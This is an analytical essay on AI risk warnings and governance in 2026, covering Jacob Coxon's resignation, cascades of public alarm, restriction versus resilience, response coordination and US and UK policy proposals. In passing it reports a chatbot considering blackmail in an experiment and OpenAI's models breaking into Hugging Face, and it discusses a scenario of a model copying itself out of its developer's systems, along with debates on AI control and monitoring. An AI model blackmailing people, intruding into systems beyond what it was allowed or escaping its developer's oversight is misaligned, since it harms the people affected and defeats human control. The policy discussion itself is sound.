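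Paid work with video creators is more direct evidence of the incentive to exaggerate. The British campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid a YouTube creator to make. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. One creator's video about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He had found that detail in Anthropic's own paper, but a creator who picks titles this way will keep moving towards the most frightening version of the evidence, whether or not it is the most representative.

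### The case for loud warnings

The argument for raising the alarm is about political power, and it has four steps:

1. The people a future catastrophe would harm can't lobby today, while AI companies can and do.
2. When voters don't care much about an issue, organised interests have more influence over it.
3. Quiet expert advice hasn't made voters care and has produced little law.
4. Loud warnings can make voters care.

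The first two steps are fairly strong. Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have backed large political funds that accuse safety campaigners of holding the country back. Polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found about 60% of people worried about losing control of AI. But the public ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment, so a politician can safely ignore that worry.

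The claim about expert advice is only partly right. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade universities, companies and governments to take extinction seriously, and most of the binding rules campaigners wanted don't exist. But the EU passed its AI Act, and California's SB 53 followed the recommendations of an expert report within months, so quiet advice can produce law, at least once politicians already want to act.

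Two public statements from 2023 offer evidence on whether alarming warnings make voters care. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no pause followed. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which leading scientists and company heads signed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero afterwards and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides connected with chatbots.

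The statements may have had more effect on governments than on the public. Price notes that the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament were all discussing extinction that year, and the UK held a summit on AI safety in November. The timing doesn't show that the statements were responsible, because ChatGPT had made AI famous a few months before the first one.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a third, more modest letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Its request avoided a weakness of the 2023 letter, which had asked competing companies to stop without giving them a way to check on one another.

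### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

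Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. Coxon says researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He believes private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Coxon's claims need different kinds of evidence. He was a good witness to what his colleagues believed, and some of them supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

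Coxon had no special evidence about whether the colleagues' beliefs are correct. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, though ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher. Hubinger's figure also covers a longer period than Coxon's, since "the next decade" runs to 2036 and "the end of the decade" is 2030.

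Coxon was most open to the charge of alarmism when he wrote, as the Associated Press reported, that AI systems "will soon" be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". He expressed no doubt about this prediction, and "hack anything" goes even further than the line Wiblin had withdrawn. Coxon was more careful when he said that AI *could* kill everyone.

The posts reached far more people than similar earlier warnings. Axios counted 142 million views within about 36 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike and Sharma had both held more senior positions. If failed warnings steadily used up the public's trust, one would expect the latest to get the least attention.

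Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument had. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September 64% of Americans in one poll opposed building them rapidly. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, which gave people who already disliked the industry a new reason to listen to someone leaving it.

The most common criticism was that this was more hype. Sceptics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month, as they seem to do about once a year, and argued that phrases such as "rogue" AI make software sound like a person and lead lawmakers to regulate a myth. That is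 a fair complaint about much of the coverage, but the software did enter a real company's systems.

### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. When many people repeat a claim, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

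A related idea, the information cascade, explains why a crowd's agreement may be weak evidence. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see what everyone before them chose. If the first two people endorse the warning, the third should do so even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the rest of the crowd copies the first two.

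The first two people are both right 49% of the time (0.7²) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3²). If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two people start again. The whole crowd therefore ends up wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%.

If a thousand people each judged independently, the majority would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade their agreement carries no more information than two independent opinions.

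Coxon's 142 million views are weaker evidence still, since many of the people who saw the post may have disagreed with it. The replies from Hubinger and Benton are stronger evidence, because both know the company and had something to lose by agreeing. But they work in the same place and read much of the same research, so they aren't fully independent of Coxon or of each other.

### What followed by December

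Politicians from both parties reacted within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu revived a proposal for an AI "kill switch". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

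On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for AI companies to slow down. Coxon told ABC News that the letter was "a substantial step". Ten days later President Trump took the opposite view, telling the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

By early December, neither the pause nor the ban that Sanders wanted had become law. California had gone further than Congress, but the stronger powers that Newsom's office recommended in November weren't law yet either. Three months is a short time to pass a law, so this doesn't show that the warning failed.

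Public alarm can also create pressure for a law before the necessary technical work is done. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, has criticised safety advocates for neglecting technical standards. A legislature that wants to act quickly has to specify what developers must test, how they must test it, and what result is good enough. Mistakes in the details can leave gaps, as when SB 53's definition of a reportable incident failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Campaigners who get a senator's attention may waste it if they have no draft standard to offer.

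This record can't show whether Coxon's post improved policy, because we don't know what would have happened without it. Amodei's letter came four days later, but Anthropic co-founders had already signed the July letter on pacing. Newsom's recommendations also followed the post, but they came after the Hugging Face incident and months of anger about data centres too. Critics' claims have the same problem. Testing Marcus's claim that doomers made AI companies more powerful would require knowing how powerful the companies would have become without the alarm, given that ChatGPT use was growing anyway.

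Researchers could answer smaller versions of the question. For example, they could send randomly chosen legislators either a dramatic warning or a sober briefing on the same bill, and compare how many ask for a meeting or sign on as sponsors. This would be much better evidence than view counts or headlines. It still couldn't show how one viral post affected a whole country, since everyone there could see it, leaving no comparison group.

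## Ways to act before the evidence is complete

A government that takes a warning about AI seriously usually has to choose what to do before anyone knows how large the danger is. It can restrict models now, prepare hospitals, power grids and other likely targets for an attack, or give itself the power to restrict models later. These options differ in how much is lost if the warning is wrong and how well they work if it is right.

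### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that some government measures are "extraordinary" and need stronger justification than ordinary ones. They look at three features:

- **Anticipated harm.** The government acts before the harm has happened or anyone has demonstrated it, for instance by banning a model that might help someone make a pathogen.
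- **Burden on people not directly responsible.** If the fear is that criminals will misuse a model, a ban on its release restricts the developer and everyone else who wanted to use it.
- **Bypassing normal process.** The government relies on an emergency declaration or executive order, when it could have passed a law that legislators debate and amend.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the reasons for it should be. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure and export controls on AI chips a modest one. They also consider a measure more extraordinary if a less restrictive one would address the same risk. Steel's proportionality test similarly favours the least costly precaution that works.

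The feature about responsibility fits misuse much better than it fits loss of control. No criminal was involved when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A rule about how OpenAI runs such tests would restrict the company directly responsible, so it would be less extraordinary than a limit on what OpenAI can sell.

### Whether restriction is brittle

Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly but is much more worried about AI's dangers. Thompson argues that AI's abilities emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, so new dangers could appear quickly in many fields. He thinks this makes AI unlike earlier general-purpose technologies and could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that he didn't specify the restrictions, so they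 mostly criticise the measures they think such a policy would need.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Even so, it has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rivals can match the best models within months, so restricting one company's model would not keep its capabilities out of reach for long. To do that, a government would also have to restrict open-weight models and online access to other capable models, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach brittle because it relies on a single barrier, which could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

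They also cite earlier American attempts to restrict software and information. The government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted these limits, and online banking now depends on encryption. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. This is a good example of why normal process matters, because legislators narrowed a sweeping ban. The encryption case is less relevant to AI, because encryption can hide a crime but can't be used to break into a hospital's network.

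Restricting access to a new model can still be valuable if it delays attackers by only a few months, provided defenders use that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and that defenders with early access fix 100 a month. If attackers get a similar model six months later, they find 400 flaws. If defenders had fixed nothing, attackers would find all 1,000, and the restriction would only have postponed the damage.

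Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a head start can help defenders, but they object to making restriction the main defence. Part of Thompson's argument still holds, because defenders can't use a head start against a danger nobody has foreseen.

### Resilience against cyberattack and biological misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan would rely more on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, organisations can prepare for cyberattacks by using AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and by paying outsiders who report flaws. They then have to fix the flaws and install the fixes on every affected machine. If an attacker still gets in, staff need to notice quickly, isolate the affected part of the network and restore lost data from backups.

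Small improvements at each step add up to a large one. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then spreading through the network, and a 40% chance of destroying the backups too. The chance of lasting damage is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%.

If defenders halve each of these chances, the combined chance falls from 4% to 0.5%. Attackers with a better model could raise these chances again, so defenders have to keep improving.

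This approach has some precedent. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the tools became an important part of defence. But the comparison is weaker for writing exploits, where Epoch AI found the clearest jump in Mythos Preview's abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that 15-year-olds took down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and small agencies are now at real risk. These organisations often have few staff to install fixes, and a tool that finds more flaws gives them more work.

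A biological attacker needs information, materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Because AI mainly helps with the information, Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen defences around the others. Companies that make DNA to order would screen their orders more carefully, and authorities would track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts would use AI to try to get past these controls and find the gaps. The controls would work just as well against an attacker who never used AI. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the central tasks with or without AI, which supports the view that practical skill is a real barrier.

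However, the biological defences are also restrictions. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own test, they burden companies and scientists, almost none of whom are responsible for the harm. These defences may still be easier to justify than limits on models, because far fewer people order synthetic DNA than use chatbots.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. One reason is that resilience takes so many people. A president can order one company to withdraw a model, but preparing thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly criticises Washington and the industry for putting resources into restricting access while underfunding long-term defences.

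Another reason is that whoever pays for a defence often gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a software company could spend $10 million to prevent $50 million of losses, but would bear only $2 million of those losses itself. Society would gain $40 million overall, but the company would lose $8 million.

### Loss of control and harms beyond recovery

Resilience depends on people having time to respond. If a malicious program starts on 1,000 computers and doubles its reach every hour, it will have reached 32,000 computers if defenders stop it after five hours, and about a million if they take ten. Repair crews who could handle the smaller number might be useless against the larger one, so the speed of a response matters more than its capacity. If a threat spread faster than people could meet to discuss it, only defences already in place would help.

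The same is partly true of loss of control. Organisations can keep models away from critical systems, monitor them from outside and prepare to shut them off, whether or not the models share human aims. Kapoor and Narayanan think such controls can manage much of the risk. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world, disagrees. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the project, argues that control is not enough without alignment. The project expects controls to work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

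The incidents of summer 2026 don't settle this. People regained control, but that is probably much easier with a reckless model than with one that resists.

A permanent loss of control would allow no recovery, so only measures taken beforehand can help. The same is true of publishing a dangerous model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain points before publication. Resilience is therefore a poor alternative to restriction for permanent loss of control. It is a good alternative for most cyberattacks and a partial one for a pandemic, which could kill many people before a vaccine was ready.

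### Coordination when prevention fails

Safeguards that stop 99% of serious attacks still have a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attacks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how to respond when it fails. A policy may specify what the company's staff will do when a model crosses a threshold, but cloud providers, power companies and government agencies don't know what the company will do, and the company doesn't know how they will respond.

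One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. There is no agreement on how serious that would be or who should act first. Other fields have prepared for comparable situations. International health rules require countries to report possible outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear agencies share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

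Uncertainty about others can also prevent people from cooperating beforehand. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a climate disaster by together contributing enough money. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Each player had less reason to contribute because the others might not.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. A company might have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

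The proposal is attractive under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. It could begin with a few willing organisations and regular practice exercises. But companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Mengesha acknowledges both problems. Mengesha also describes company policies as containing firm promises to halt, although Anthropic had weakened its promise in February 2026. If companies are less likely to halt than the paper assumes, a shared response plan is more necessary.

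### Radical optionality

A government can also prepare to regulate without restricting much yet. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend hiring experts, building the capacity to test models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report information. They would also let regulators update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a law. The aim is to keep as many good choices open as possible.

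Winter and Bullock assume that AI might transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that AI will eventually need some regulation and that a competent regulator takes a long time to build, so they think waiting fails. They object that precaution can push development to countries with less oversight, and that a rule based on uncertainty gives governments little idea of what to regulate.

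A calculation with invented numbers shows how the three approaches compare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious danger will appear within a few years. Without preparation, the government would respond too late and society would lose 100. Restricting models now would cost 8 and prevent the loss. Building capacity would cost 1, and if the danger appeared, the government would pay 8 for restrictions then and still suffer a loss of 10 because of the delay. The average costs are:

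| | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Restrict now | 8 | 8 |
| Build capacity | 1 + 10% × (8 + 10) | 2.8 |

Building capacity has by far the lowest average cost here, but only if the government uses that capacity well. If officials acted in time in only half of the dangerous cases, the average cost would rise to 6.9. If they did so in fewer than about 37%, restricting models now would cost less. Officials could also restrict models needlessly, and doing so in a fifth of the cases where there was no danger would add another 1.4 to the average cost.

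Winter and Bullock say that the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That may be true of hiring experts, but less so of the mandatory tests they also suggest. They go further and argue that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth its cost, because the stakes are so high. This is close to the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, and their proposal doesn't need it, because the calculation above favours building capacity even without astronomical stakes.

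### The United States in June 2026

The United States had the beginnings of such a system but removed them. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, another order three days later effectively ended the testing requirements.

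Anthropic then announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials began to consider controls (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and others in the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

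On 2 June, Trump signed a milder order. Under it, the government would develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and companies could voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models (Lemon, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Is Strategic, Not Merely Deregulatory*). An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, but the final order shortened it to 30. The order also disclaims any power to require "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the classified test would still give a future government much of what it would need for a mandatory system.

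Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model. Anthropic withdrew both from everyone and didn't restore them until 1 July, 19 days later. Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that there was "no actual policy to criticize" because the government had published no text. Cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to reverse the ban. Hendrix reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that the ban also made foreign governments fear that Washington might revoke their access to American models case by case.

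The Center for American Progress argues that these controls effectively turned the voluntary framework into licensing. Licensing normally requires developers to get permission before releasing a product. The order doesn't, but a company that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its best models has a strong reason to ask. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

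The charge is therefore largely right about the pressure on companies. In other ways, this system was worse than licensing, which normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Conner found in October that the government still hadn't released its framework. On the day of the order, the ICLE had warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping and favour established companies.

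The lack of rules probably made this improvisation more likely. If officials fear a model but have no legal power to require a test or a particular safeguard, they must either do nothing or use whatever broad power they already have. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as further evidence that companies and governments need a more stable system. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* adds that a government without a shared understanding of risk can't explain why it restricts one model while similar abilities remain available elsewhere.

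But rules might not have been enough. The government had created a review process only ten days earlier and didn't wait for it to work. Ball also describes growing hostility between the administration and Anthropic, and a hostile government can ignore a good process. A law could at least have given Anthropic clearer grounds for a challenge. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Biden's testing order had a related weakness, since the next president could cancel it in a day.

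### Two proposals for standing rules

Two documents published late in 2026 propose putting such powers into law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. The institute can't demand a model before release, require a company to disclose an incident, or make a company act when its safety assessment differs from the institute's. The committee lists ten gaps in the country's rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, addresses most of them, though it was written for governments in general.

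| Gap in the UK's rules | Microsoft's proposal |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Government safety standards, with stricter limits as AI research becomes more autonomous |
| Legal power to get access to models | Mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Assessments by qualified outsiders |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Controls outside the model, including an emergency brake for high-risk systems |
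| Safety evidence before release | Company, independent and government tests |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory reports of critical incidents and protected sharing of near misses |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Powers agreed in advance, up to limits on computing power or public control |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No section on this |
| Liability and compensation | No section on this |
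| Protection for whistleblowers | No section on this |

Microsoft's proposal has no section on liability, which isn't surprising from a large AI company proposing rules for its own industry. It also has no section on irreversible release, and this omission matters more because a mandatory test is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights. The proposed tests would cost a small developer proportionally more than they would cost Microsoft. But Microsoft also proposes that companies selling computing power check who their customers are, which would create work for its own cloud business.

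As part of its plan for resilience, Microsoft wants governments and companies to repair software and improve the screening of DNA orders in the period between a breakthrough and its wider spread. The committee goes further on legal duties. It suggests that, as well as targeted rules, the UK may need a duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

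Neither a company's threshold nor a mandatory test determines what to do when a result is unclear. If a law required testing without assigning the burden of proof, officials would again have to improvise.

The UK government seems to want some of the powers without a general AI law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out new principles on AI safety after the AI Security Institute warned in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

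A week later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law because it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The committee itself notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. The worry is reasonable for strict national limits, but much less so for whistleblower protection or incident reports, which would give a company little reason to leave.

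### What both camps accept

Kapoor and Narayanan's three features separate these measures fairly well:

| | Acts on anticipated harm | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software and keeping backups | Partly, since attacks already happen | Little | No |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Yes, suppliers and customers | No, if a legislature requires it |
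| Radical optionality | Yes, but with few restrictions at first | Little, mostly through reporting | No, if a legislature approves it |
| Voluntary early access | Yes | Little, if it stays voluntary | Yes |
| June export controls | Yes | Yes, Anthropic's users | Yes |
| Mandatory tests and powers to halt | Yes | Yes, for misuse; less so for loss of control | No, if a legislature approves them |

Precaution through legislation is therefore less extraordinary than precaution by decree, even when it restricts the same companies. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on much of this. In November 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters joined Kapoor and Narayanan to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Some of them had attended a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and largely failed to find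 any.

The group agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reasons for thinking their systems safe. They wanted independent auditors to examine models both during and at the end of training, which SB 53 doesn't require. They also supported stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

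This agreement is impressive because one side expects AI to transform the world within a decade and the other expects its effects to spread gradually. But only a handful of writers took part, all of whom take AI seriously, and none of them wants governments to wait for strong evidence of harm before making any new rule.

None of the essay's 11 points would give a government the power to stop a release. Both the Commons committee and Microsoft want the law to include that power. A supporter of evidence-led governance could accept such a power if the law specified what evidence officials needed before using it. A supporter of precautionary governance would want officials to be able to use it when a developer's evidence of safety was too weak, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.
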